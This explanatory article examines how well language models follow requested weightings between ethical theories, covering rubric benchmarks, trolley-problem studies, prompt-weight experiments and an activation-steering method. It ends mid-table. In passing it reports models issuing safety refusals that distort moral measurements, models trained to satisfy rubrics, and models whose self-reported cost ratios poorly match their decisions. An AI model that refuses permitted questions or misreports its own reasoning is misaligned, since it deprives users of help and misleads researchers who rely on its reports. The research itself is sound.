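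Chiu and colleagues scored 14 models separately on their answers and on their "thinking traces", the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

| Theory | Thinking traces: mean (lowest–highest model) | Final answers: mean (lowest–highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 (44.6–75.4) | 77.4 (70.4–81.3) |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 (33.3–79.0) | 76.0 (66.4–81.8) |
| Contractualism | 62.6 (41.3–72.0) | 73.1 (62.9–79.4) |
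| Virtue ethics | 58.0 (27.9–74.7) | 73.5 (63.6–78.5) |
| Contractarianism | 56.7 (27.3–72.2) | 68.8 (55.0–78.3) |

The paper's headline results are for the traces, where the gaps between models are large. Much of that spread probably reflects how much working each developer shows, since developers of closed models tend to release only a generated summary of the trace. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged 35.0 on its traces and 73.4 on its answers. The answers are also what users read. On those, deontology and utilitarianism are 1.4 points apart, and no model scores below 66 on either, so there is no obvious failure at either end of the scale between the two theories in the daughter's request.

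Models score somewhat lower on the other theories. Chiu and colleagues ran a linear mixed-effects analysis on the trace scores, which accounts for some models scoring higher than others overall. The differences between theories were far larger than chance would produce (F(4,52) = 19.71, p < 0.001). In follow-up comparisons, models scored higher on both deontology and utilitarianism than on virtue ethics and contractarianism. They suggest this may be because deontology and utilitarianism are more common in academic writing, or because training on human preferences indirectly favours them.

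Another possible explanation is that virtue ethics had harder scenarios or stricter rubrics. Each theory had its own 30 scenarios and its own rubrics, and the analysis adjusts for differences between models but not between scenarios. Giving all five theories the same scenarios would rule out harder scenarios as the cause, but the rubrics could still differ in strictness.

For the general scenarios, the experts sorted their criteria into five kinds. The models' final answers did worst on the criteria for weighing and integrating competing considerations, satisfying 64.9% of them, compared with 85.1% of the criteria on avoiding harmful or illegal advice. This weakness is directly relevant to weighted requests, because answering a request for a 70/30 mix consists largely of weighing considerations.

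### Newer models and a dispute about the rubrics

The available scores for 2026 models show little progress, though they cover the general scenarios rather than the theory set. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports 73.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70.2 for GPT-5.4. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.1, and Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, scored 72.4.

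Zhu and Lazar blame the rubrics. The experts were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, and to avoid criteria that fit only one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against that instruction and rewrite those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. In total, 44% of the criteria were changed, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

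This is good evidence that a score of 65 doesn't mean a third of the reasoning was bad, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. Two of the models under test helped rewrite the rubrics, and even a model as small as Gemma 3 4B then scored 89.0, so the new version hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar did not rewrite the theory rubrics, so nobody knows how many of them have the same fault.

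Human scores would help in interpreting the models' scores. Chiu and colleagues had philosophers write careful arguments of about 500 words for 30 general scenarios, and these averaged 0.53 to 0.55. If that is the models' scale divided by 100, the philosophers did worse than the average model's final answer, which scored 72.3. Length is a likely reason, since the models' answers were about 4,900 characters long and a longer text has more chances to meet each criterion.

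Models can also learn to satisfy rubrics. Zhang and colleagues used rubrics as the reward in further training, and one 7-billion-parameter model's score on the theory scenarios rose from 0.45 to 0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score doesn't show whether the training taught the model to reason better within each theory or to mention what graders look for.

### Good reasons and the wrong verdict

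A high score also doesn't show that a model reached the theory's verdict. This is deliberate on the general scenarios. For example, the expedition rubric gives 3 points for a clear conclusion, whether that is to climb or to turn back. Chiu and colleagues had a second group of philosophers argue for the opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases, and the two sets of arguments scored almost the same (p = 0.56 for the difference).

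They did not repeat that check on the theory scenarios, where a neutral answer would be less appropriate. In some cases, the instructions allowed a rubric for act utilitarianism to include a criterion that states the correct verdict. But with 23 criteria of average weight, a +3 criterion is worth only about 6 points out of 100. A model could discuss everyone's welfare in detail, recommend the act that makes people worse off, and still score about 94.

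Reasons and verdicts do seem to be connected. In another experiment on the general scenarios, Chiu and colleagues replaced a model's thinking with a philosopher's argument for the action it had not chosen. Models switched to that action in 81% to 92% of cases. When the argument supported the action they had already chosen, they changed their decision less than 10% of the time. So text in the thinking trace can affect the choice, although this doesn't prove that a model's own reasons normally affect it.

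In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) counted models' verdicts to see how they change when a prompt names a theory. They asked 14 models whether to pull the lever in 27 variants of the trolley problem, using ten versions of the prompt. Nine told the model to be guided by an outlook such as utilitarianism, deontology or family loyalty, and the tenth named none. Each model answered yes or no and explained why, for 3,780 answers in all.

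The models pulled the lever 82% of the time under utilitarianism, 66% with no outlook named and 63% under deontology. Naming utilitarianism moved the verdicts by 16 points, while naming deontology moved them by only 3. Answers contradicted their explanations most often under deontology, at 14% against 5% for utilitarianism. Ding and colleagues describe models that listed a rule against harming innocents and then, when the stakes were high, decided by consequences. These models failed to follow a theory that had been given 100% of the weight, and a rubric that graded only their reasons could miss that failure.

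These percentages are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because Ding and colleagues had no list of correct deontological verdicts to compare them with. In one scenario, pulling the lever saves five people and destroys the Mona Lisa, which is probably an agreement case. Many deontologists also accept pulling the lever in the original problem, where doing so saves five people but kills one. So 63% might be too high or about right. Ding and colleagues also report the rate of paying a bribe under utilitarianism as 0% in one place and 41% in another, so their figures for individual scenarios need to be read with care.

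The narrow range would still cause trouble for anyone who tested weights on these problems. If a 70/30 request meant a simulated crowd, the models should pull the lever in

0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 63% = 76.3%

of cases. Each further 10 points of weight would add 1.9 percentage points, or about half a decision per model over 27 scenarios. A tester would need far more scenarios, or scenarios on which the theories clearly conflict.

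Whether models are harder to steer toward deontology or consequentialism seems to depend on the models and the task. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas that Benedict Brady ran on 2026 models. Instructions to reason deontologically had more effect than instructions to reason consequentially, the reverse of the trolley result. In many of the dilemmas, a user wants something improper done, so a model can appear deontological just by refusing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers changed most under instructions, also refused more often when given either kind of moral instruction.

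Refusals have misled researchers before. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an earlier trolley study in which GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to sacrifice one person for several. He found that the question "Should I…?" had triggered safety refusals. When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, 99% of GPT-4o's answers were utilitarian. A tester should count a refusal as a missing verdict, not as a deontological one.

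### When a theory has no single verdict

All of this assumes that each theory has a verdict, but often there is none that the theory's supporters would agree on.

Kant's test applies to the maxim behind an act, and the same act can fit several maxims. The expedition leader might be acting on "I will accept a small risk on a climb to gain medical knowledge", which everyone could perhaps adopt. A critic might describe the maxim as "I will take a confused man higher up a mountain to save my grant", which looks like using Alex merely as a means. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that Kant's rule is useless without stipulating which descriptions of an act count. The definition in MoReBench-Theory doesn't stipulate this. It also lists a duty not to violate rights and a duty to promote others' happiness, without stating which takes priority.

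Utilitarianism has a clear criterion, but applying it requires facts that a scenario may not contain. Suppose Alex's death would be a loss of 100 units of well-being and the research a gain of 5. Going on has the higher expected value only if his risk of dying is below 5%. Two careful utilitarians who estimate the risk at 2% and 10% will disagree about what to do, and in the scenario nobody knows how fast he might get worse. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to write the longer scenarios and instructed it to include incomplete information and a very hard choice. Scenarios written this way suit a test of reasoning but are a poor source of verdicts.

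The theory can also leave open how to measure what it values. The benchmark's definition of utilitarianism allows well-being to mean happiness, satisfied preferences or fulfilled needs. In one of the trolley problems, only 29% of answers under utilitarianism chose to sacrifice a cat to save five lobsters. The low share could reflect a mistake or a reasonable view about how much lobsters feel.

Older datasets hid the problem by giving each item one correct label. The best known is ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, with separate parts for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common-sense morality. Zhang and colleagues criticize the labels in such datasets as sparse and subjective. A more serious problem for testing fidelity is that the labels have little to do with the theories. Many of the deontology items ask whether an excuse for not doing a chore is reasonable,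 which a model can answer well without considering a maxim. The utilitarianism items ask which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it, so the model doesn't have to add up welfare across people or choose an act.

A model that faithfully follows a requested theory can score poorly against labels like these. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested six OpenAI models on 100 scenarios drawn from ETHICS and similar datasets. Models that reasoned step by step matched the labels 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any theory, and 53.4% when they had to keep to one. They conclude that the constraint is counterproductive, but they had the models apply each of five theories in turn and scored all the answers to a scenario against the same label. Wherever the theories conflict, even a model that applied each one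 perfectly would miss the label under at least one.

A tester who wants to score verdicts can avoid some of this by choosing cases differently. The scenario can state the outcomes and their probabilities, and the prompt can specify which version of each theory to apply. Several specialists in each theory can then judge the case independently, and the tester can use a theory's verdict if all of its specialists agree.

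When specialists in the same theory disagree about a case, the tester can drop it or adjust the target to reflect the split. Suppose 80% of the utilitarian specialists and 30% of the Kantian ones would permit a certain lie. A model that faithfully followed weights of 70% utilitarian and 30% Kantian would then permit it 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of the time. A model that permitted the lie in 70% of its answers would be 5 percentage points too high.

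## Weights written into the prompt

After checking each theory at 100%, a tester can move on to the settings in between. The easiest way to request them is to type the percentages into the prompt. Yuan and colleagues tried this on two open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, as a baseline for their own method, which changes a model's internal states. The results they presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 include one baseline row for each model. No other published experiment seems to have put percentage weights on ethical theories into a prompt and measured the output, so these two rows deserve a closer look than the paper gives them.

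The 495 test dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini shortened the posts. The model receives the two weights in each prompt and must give a verdict, followed by one sentence of reasons that begins by naming a theory. Yuan and colleagues varied the utilitarian weight from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, making 5,445 requests per model.

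### From one word to a score

The main measurement is the next-word score introduced earlier, U, which is the probability that the model names utilitarianism after "From a", divided by the combined probability of the two theories' names. The realised share for a setting is the average of U over all the dilemmas at that setting.

The hard-label rate is a cruder measure that uses the finished answers. An answer counts as utilitarian if it mentions only utilitarianism and as deontological if it mentions only deontology. Yuan and colleagues discard the rest. With 360 utilitarian answers, 120 deontological ones and 15 discards, the rate is 360/480, or 75%. The two measures agree closely where both are available. With no weights in the prompt, Llama's utilitarian share is 62.5% by next-word probability and 60.9% by hard labels, and Vicuna's is 80.9% and 81.9%.

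Three more numbers measure how the share responds to the weights. An invented example with two dilemmas and five settings is enough to calculate all three.

| Requested weight on utilitarianism | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, dilemma 1 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 80% | 99% |
| U, dilemma 2 | 2% | 45% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Realised share (average) | 1.5% | 24% | 51% | 88% | 98.5% |

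Mean absolute error measures calibration. It is the average gap between the realised share and the requested weight, ignoring the sign:

(1.5 + 1 + 1 + 13 + 1.5) / 5 = 3.6 percentage points

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures whether U rises in the same order as the weights. For each dilemma, rank the n settings by requested weight and again by U, and call the difference between a setting's two ranks d. If there are no ties,

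ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Dilemma 1 has every setting in the right order, so ρ is 1. In dilemma 2, the 50% and 75% settings are swapped, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The average ρ is 0.95.

The monotonicity violation rate is the share of steps from one setting to the next at which U falls. Each dilemma has four steps, and U falls only once, in dilemma 2, so the rate is one in eight, or 12.5%.

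Yuan and colleagues average over dilemmas before they compare the result with the target, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The combined error is 3.6 points, but dilemma 1 alone has an error of 14.8 points and dilemma 2 an error of 18.4. At 50%, the answers to one dilemma are almost wholly deontological and the answers to the other almost wholly utilitarian. A low error is therefore possible even when the answers to each dilemma are completely one-sided. That is fine for a user who wants a simulated crowd, but it is little evidence that the model can act as a single adviser with mixed convictions.

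### The curves behind the errors

The paper gives the deviation of each realised share from its target. Adding the target back recovers the curves.

| Requested weight on utilitarianism | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, realised share | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 37% | 76% | 91% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna, realised share | 0% | 8% | 23% | 44% | 75% | 89% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

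The mean absolute error is 15.1 points for Llama and 17.4 for Vicuna. A model that ignored the weights and named each theory half the time would have an error of 27.3 points. One that always named the heavier theory, and split its answers evenly when the weights were equal, would have an error of 18.2 points, only slightly higher than either model's.

Raising the weight on utilitarianism almost never lowers the utilitarian share for Llama or Vicuna. Llama's violation rate is 0.000 and Vicuna's is 0.002, or about ten falls in nearly 5,000 steps. Their rank correlations are 0.927 and 0.871, respectively. However, the share is often 20 or 30 points from the requested weight.

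However, a model can get good order scores without following the requested weights closely. Only a fall counts as a violation, so a model that gave the same share at every setting would have a violation rate of zero. A high rank correlation is harder to get, but a model that simply switched from 0% U at the five lowest settings to 100% at the other six would have a ρ of 0.87, the same as Vicuna's. Llama has essentially no falls, so its ρ must be below 1 because of ties. At the ends of the scale, U gets so close to 0% or 100% that neighbouring settings become indistinguishable.

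Yuan and colleagues call the prompt method "largely insensitive" on Llama, which is fair for low and high weights but misleading for those in the middle. Llama's share moves by 3 points between weights of 0 and 30% and by 9 points between 70% and 100%, but it climbs by 88 points between 30% and 70%, more than twice as fast as it should. A user who moved a slider from 40% to 60% would see the named theory change in about two thirds of the answers. The weights strongly affect Llama's answers, but they work more like a choice between two options than a scale.

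Llama switches to mostly naming utilitarianism at a requested utilitarian weight of about 53%, and Vicuna at about 32%, both estimated by interpolating between settings. Vicuna's stronger preference for utilitarianism when the prompt contains no weights may explain why it switches at such a low weight. Llama's behavior is harder to explain, because it names utilitarianism 62% of the time with no weights but only 37% of the time when the prompt requests an even split. An apparently neutral instruction therefore moved it 26 points towards deontology. The prompt template lists deontology first, which might have some influence, but the same instruction in the same order moved Vicuna 8 points towards utilitarianism.

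### What the prompt actually requests

The switch may not be a failure of calibration, because a fully obedient model could also produce it with this prompt. The tie-break decides close cases in favor of the heavier theory, so every case the model finds close should get the utilitarian answer at 60/40 and the deontological answer at 40/60. If most of the dilemmas are close, an obedient model will produce a steep curve.

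The answer format has the same effect. The model must give a reason that states the "main ethical framework" it relied on. For someone who gives utilitarianism 70% of the weight, that framework is utilitarianism in every case, so naming deontology in three answers out of ten would be an odd way to comply. It would make sense if the weights described a group of people, but the prompt doesn't mention one.

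On this reading, the right target is 0% at every setting below 50% and 100% at every setting above it, with no particular target at 50%. The published numbers are enough to score both targets on the other ten settings.

| Mean absolute error over ten settings | Target: share equals weight | Target: always the heavier theory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 15.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Vicuna | 15.2 points | 15.3 points |

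Llama looks poorly calibrated against the first target and fairly accurate against the second. Vicuna does equally badly on both because it often names utilitarianism when deontology is heavier (75% of the time at 40/60 and 44% at 30/70). The two models have similar errors by the paper's measure, but they may be failing in different ways, or Llama may hardly be failing at all. Some rules for combining theories also recommend an abrupt switch, which is another reason not to assume that a straight line is correct.

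The format also excludes the answer that many users would consider best. If a model responds to a 70/30 request by weighing the welfare at stake against the competing duty and explaining why welfare matters more in this case, Yuan and colleagues count the response as non-compliant and drop it, because a response that names both theories has no single label. As a result, every answer in the data sides with a single theory. The published discard rates are mostly low, but they cover the internal steering method, so they don't show how often the weighted prompts produced a blended answer.

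Rerunning the experiment without the tie-break sentence would show how much of the switch comes from that sentence. Removing the requirement for one main theory would be harder, because the next-word measure depends on it.

### How much a theory's name is worth

The prompt includes the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism" beside their percentages, and the score depends on which of the two words the model then writes. A model could therefore score well without any moral reasoning by copying the word next to the larger number. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models encode moral theories internally, leaves theory names out of its prompts for a similar reason. It argues that naming a theory turns the exercise into a test of instruction-following and encourages models to match keywords, such as "utilitarian" with "maximize welfare".

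The human check described earlier is partly reassuring, because the justifications usually fitted the named theory. But a fitting justification is easy to write once the theory has been named. Most everyday disputes can be discussed in terms of either harm or duty, and the theory named first can determine which of them the model mentions.

Yuan and colleagues state that they study which perspective a model reasons from, not which moral verdict it reaches, so whether the verdict changes along with the named theory is a separate question. They also did not sort the Reddit dilemmas by whether the theories conflict or agree, so it is unclear how often a change of theory should have changed the verdict.

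Some evidence suggests that models change the ethical theory they name more readily than they change their verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models on 100 moral scenarios, with and without extended thinking, three times per configuration. The models gave a verdict and chose a label for their own reasoning from six options, including utilitarian, deontological and care ethics. Across the three repeats, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the configuration, and the label varied on 4 to 22. The gap is partly due to the format, since the models had six labels to choose from but only two verdicts. Even so, a model can evidently name a different theory while giving the same verdict.

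The effect sizes support the same conclusion. In the prompt-only experiment, going from 0 to 100% utilitarianism moved the share of utilitarian names by 100 points on both models. Ding and colleagues counted verdicts in their trolley experiment, and switching the prompt from deontology to utilitarianism moved those by only 19 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and dilemmas were different, but a tester who had seen only the change in names would badly overestimate the likely change in verdicts.

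A U of 91% is the probability that "utilitarianism" is the next word, not the model's degree of commitment to utilitarianism in that answer. Models are poor at making such probabilities match a number they have been given. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes models that are told a coin lands heads 70% of the time. They report the odds correctly when asked, but when told to flip the coin, they assign next-word probabilities to "heads" and "tails" that don't match those odds. Llama might likewise have been able to repeat that its weights were 70/30 while giving "utilitarianism" a 91% chance of being the next word.

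U also leaves out the probability of any other answer. If "utilitarianism" has a probability of 0.02 and "deontology" 0.01, U is 67%, even though the model was 97% likely to write something else.

### Numerical weights on newer models

Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B date from 2023 and are very small by current standards. Vicuna is a retrained version of Llama 2, so results from the two models are hardly independent. There seems to be no published test of prompts that assign percentage weights to ethical theories on any model released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that put other kinds of numbers into prompts.

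Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request 100 separate times. When the requested probability was 45%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" 2% of the time. Plotted against the requested probability, its rate of "1" answers was almost a perfect step at 50%, and setting the sampling randomness to its maximum made almost no difference. Seven other models behaved the same way. In a more realistic task, five models had to assign a piece of genetic sequence to gene A or gene B so that the final totals would reflect the genes' true activity. All five worked out that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost never did.

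A steep switch at 50% is therefore not limited to ethics or to old models, but its cause may differ between studies. Yang and Zhang requested random answers, so their step is plainly an error. Yuan and colleagues never asked for randomness, so their prompt may have invited the switch. Either way, the result is discouraging for someone simulating a crowd. If the prompt gives odds of 70% for a utilitarian and 30% for a deontologist, a hundred separate requests could easily produce a hundred utilitarians.

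Requesting several answers in one reply helps, because the model can adjust for what it has already written. Yang and Zhang scored the curves from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (a perfect step). Gemini's average over all the answers in a reply scored 0.50 with two answers per reply, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten. However, the mixtures varied less than chance would produce. When the target was 15%, most models repeatedly gave exactly one "1" in ten answers, while random sampling would sometimes give three or none. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) also finds that frontier models struggle to follow a stated distribution, and proposes a prompting technique as a remedy. Models that can run code have an easier solution, since Yang and Zhang report that they write a correct random-number program when explicitly asked to.

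A study of medical triage is a closer parallel to the single adviser because a number sets the trade-off within each decision. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether patients should go to an emergency department. The prompt stated how bad it was to miss an emergency relative to sending someone unnecessarily. The seven ratios ranged from 1:100 to 100:1, equivalent to weights of about 1% to 99% on avoiding missed emergencies.

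What makes this a proper test is that each ratio implies a correct decision. Suppose a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Then the model should refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

1 / (1 + 10) = 9%

In separate requests that didn't mention costs, Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. They then used 1,248 case variants to infer the ratio that best explained the model's decisions. If a model referred most patients it had rated above 9% and few it had rated below, its inferred ratio was about 10:1, regardless of its stated priorities. This approach doesn't depend on a label, and it allows each case to have its own switching point.

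OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed the ratios well when they reasoned first but otherwise hardly adjusted. Stating the probability threshold directly instead of the cost ratio gave similar results.

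Llama-2 and Vicuna had to give their verdict straight away, so they most resemble the small triage models without reasoning. Yet Llama-2 responded sharply to the requested weights, while those models barely responded. This may be because Llama-2 only had to name a different theory, whereas the triage models had to change their decisions. If so, counting Llama-2's verdicts might have shown much less change than counting the theories it named.

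In an earlier experiment with the same method, models followed the requested weights less closely. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout explicit penalties for false alarms, missed diagnoses and deferring the decision, across four diagnostic tasks. The recovered ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but many stopped short or overshot. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Tests of decisions can thus reveal failures of monotonicity as well as calibration, a problem that barely shows up in the theory names.

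Progress on triage may not carry over to ethical theories. Telling a model that a missed emergency is "ten times worse" than an unnecessary visit specifies how to trade off two possible outcomes of one decision. To follow "70% utilitarian" in the same way, even GPT-5.4 would first have to supply its own exchange rate between welfare and duty, because the percentage doesn't specify one.

The tester also cannot find out which exchange rate a model used simply by asking it. In the diagnosis experiment, the cost ratios that models reported were poor guides to their decisions. With minimal reasoning, the costs that GPT-5 reported accounted for 24% of its decisions, while the costs recovered from its behaviour accounted for 82%. With high reasoning, the figures were 58% and 75%.

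## Weights set inside the network

Yuan and colleagues compare prompting with a method that leaves the weights out of the prompt and instead uses them as numbers to edit the model's activations while it writes. On Llama-2, this cuts the mean error from 15.1 points to 2.2. Both experiments use the same dilemmas, answer format and score, so the improvement is in how often the model names each theory.

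Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci look for places in the network where the two theories seem to diverge. They block one path or the other there and compare the activations under the two blockages to get a pair of directions. They do this once per model. When someone asks a question, software adjusts the activations along those directions to fit the requested weights.

### Finding and blocking the paths

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. The second is a feed-forward network, which processes each word separately using small units that each respond to some pattern in their input. Llama-2-7B has 32 attention heads and about 11,000 of these units per layer. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, the list of activations that passes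 from layer to layer.

To find the relevant heads, Yuan and colleagues used 18,200 deontology items and 13,700 utilitarianism items from ETHICS, the older dataset with one label per item. For each head they fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts an item's label from the head's output. A head in Llama counts as relevant to a theory if the predicted and actual labels of unseen items have a rank correlation above 0.40. Heads relevant to both theories are called "shared". Llama has at least one shared head in 25 of its 32 layers, and layer 15 has 23 shared heads.

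A head could pass both tests without carrying anything specific to either theory. The ETHICS items have so little to do with the theories that a head that tracks how good or bad something sounds might predict both sets of labels. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a 2026 conference paper on 13 open models, partly supports this suspicion. It finds that each theory has its own direction within a small region of activation space that tracks endorsement in general, but one theory's direction can be used in place of another's. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge criticism of ETHICS and reply that the places they found with it also work on the Reddit dilemmas.

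They chose the feed-forward units without using moral data. A model's output matrix holds one list of numbers for each word fragment the model can write, and a fragment becomes more probable as the residual stream aligns more closely with its list. They compared the list for the first fragment of "deontology" with the input weights of every unit and kept the units whose alignment was at least half a standard deviation above the layer's average. They did the same for "utilitarianism".

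About 31% of Llama's units were on the utilitarian list and 30% were on the deontological one. The cut-off alone can explain these figures, because about 31% of values in any bell-shaped distribution lie that far above the average. The same procedure would probably find as many units for an unrelated concept. The two lists share 9.9% of all units, close to the 9.3% expected by chance for unrelated lists of this size.

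A layer with shared heads is a branch point if its two lists of units differ. All 25 such layers in Llama are branch points, so the edits are less local than the name suggests. To push the model towards utilitarianism, the software recalculates the units found only on the deontological list as if the shared heads had produced nothing. Those units still receive the output of the remaining heads, and all other units get their normal input. The paper calls this method Convergent-Divergent Routing.

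Blocking alone has a large effect. Here is the share of utilitarian names, measured by next-word probability, for Llama-2, Vicuna and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat, a similarly small model from the Chinese company 01.AI.

| Model | No intervention | Deontological path blocked | Utilitarian path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5 | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

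Llama and Yi shift as intended. The paper describes Vicuna as showing a "milder response" when the deontological path is blocked, but Vicuna's utilitarian share drops by 20 points when it should rise. The paper also has no control that blocks an equal number of randomly chosen units, so it is hard to know how much the careful selection contributes.

### A pair of directions

Blocking gives only two settings, but a 70/30 request needs one in between. Yuan and colleagues ran each model on 14,167 Reddit dilemmas, first with one path blocked, then with the other. At every branch point they recorded the residual stream, averaged over the words of each answer. This gave two sets of points for each layer, one utilitarian and one deontological.

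The common recipe for a steering vector would draw a line between the centres of the two clouds. Common Spatial Patterns, a technique from the analysis of EEG brain recordings, compares their spread instead. It subtracts each cloud's average and looks for the direction w that maximises

(variance of the utilitarian cloud along w) / (variance of the deontological cloud along w)

The direction with the highest ratio becomes the "utilitarian" direction, u, and the one with the lowest becomes the "deontological" direction, d. In a two-dimensional example with independent coordinates, the utilitarian cloud has a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the deontological cloud has a variance of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. The ratios are 9 and 0.25, so u is horizontal and d is vertical. As *Scatter-based common spatial patterns* (2023) explains, the extreme ratios mark directions in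 which one class varies a lot and the other very little. Variation common to both clouds, such as the topic of the dilemma, has a ratio near 1, so the method does not select it.

A cloud is equally spread out along w and −w, so the technique can't establish which way along u is "more utilitarian", and the published formulas contain no rule for choosing. The choice matters because the next step treats a larger value along u as more utilitarian. Still, the directions do pick up a difference between the blockages. At layer 17 of Llama, the two clouds separate clearly when plotted along u and d, but overlap a good deal along the directions of greatest overall variance.

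The technique also did much better than two other methods of extracting directions. When the requested utilitarian weight was 40%, Llama's utilitarian share was almost 100% with contrastive principal component analysis and 96% with partial least squares.

### The smallest edit that fits the weights

Let h be the residual stream at a branch point. The product u·h, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far h extends along u. Yuan and colleagues define a score for each theory,

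s_U = k(u·h) and s_D = k(d·h)

where k is a scaling constant that they set to 1. The softmax function, which language models also use to turn scores into next-word probabilities, converts these scores into shares:

utilitarian share = e^(s_U) / (e^(s_U) + e^(s_D))

The aim is to change h so that this share equals p, the requested weight on utilitarianism. The deontological share then has to be 1 − p. Dividing the deontological share by the utilitarian one cancels the denominators and leaves

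e^(s_D − s_U) = (1 − p)/p

or, after taking logarithms,

s_D − s_U = ln((1 − p)/p)

Now write a for d − u and Δ for the edit. The edited stream h + Δ has to satisfy

k·a·(h + Δ) = ln((1 − p)/p)

Infinitely many edits would do this, and the method uses the shortest, to disturb the model as little as possible. Any edit consists of a part along a and a part at right angles to a. The part at right angles adds length without changing a·Δ, so the shortest edit has none and must be a multiple of a. Substituting Δ = c·a into the requirement gives

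c = [ln((1 − p)/p)/k − a·h] / |a|²

where |a|² is a·a. The paper calls this procedure Dual Logit Calibration.

For a two-dimensional example at 70/30, take u = (1, 0), d = (0, 1), k = 1 and h = (2, 3). The scores are 2 for utilitarianism and 3 for deontology, so the utilitarian share starts at 1/(1 + e), or 27%. The edit then works out as follows:

- a = (−1, 1), so a·h = 1 and |a|² = 2.
- ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847.
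- c = (−0.847 − 1)/2 = −0.924.
- Δ = (0.924, −0.924), so the edited stream is (2.924, 2.076).

The difference between the scores is now −0.847, and the utilitarian share is 1/(1 + e^(−0.847)) = 70%.

If the stream had started at (5, 1), with a utilitarian share of 98%, the same formula would have lowered that share to 70%. The edit therefore removes any difference the dilemma made along this direction, so the daughter's lie to her dying father and a lie about a parking space leave the layer with the same balance between u and d. Many rules for combining theories let the strength of each theory's reasons in the particular case affect the decision, but this procedure fixes the balance at 70/30 in every case. Other parts of the stream must still carry information about the case, because the probability of naming utilitarianism varies between dilemmas at the same setting.

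At requests of 0% and 100% the logarithm is infinite, so the software adds a small constant to both weights. The paper doesn't give its size. A request for 90% utilitarianism needs a score difference of −2.2. If the constant were one in a million, a request for 100% would need a much larger difference of −13.8. This might explain why some side effects occur mostly at the ends of the scale. Vicuna broke the answer format more often at both ends, and Vicuna and Yi did noticeably worse on maths, trivia and translation only near 0% utilitarianism. Otherwise the models mostly kept their general abilities, though Llama took about 50% longer to produce each word fragment.

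### How closely the names follow the weights

The edit guarantees a 70/30 balance between two internal scores. The later layers and the choice of words can still affect the answer, so only an experiment can show whether the model names utilitarianism 70% of the time. These are the realised shares on the 495 test dilemmas, rounded to whole percentages.

| Requested weight on utilitarianism | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
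|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1% | 5% | 17% | 29% | 41% | 51% | 62% | 72% | 83% | 94% | 99% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 16% | 32% | 42% | 52% | 57% | 77% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Yi-1.5 | 7% | 11% | 8% | 17% | 42% | 70% | 72% | 75% | 78% | 84% | 86% |

The mean absolute error is 2.2 points for Llama, 4.7 for Vicuna and 8.6 for Yi. Llama's line is close to straight. Yi's share climbs by 53 points between 30% and 50% but by only 16 points over the upper half of the scale, so it behaves more like a switch between two settings.

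Yuan and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of steering activations as well as with the prompt.

| Mean absolute error, in points | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 15.1 | 17.4 |
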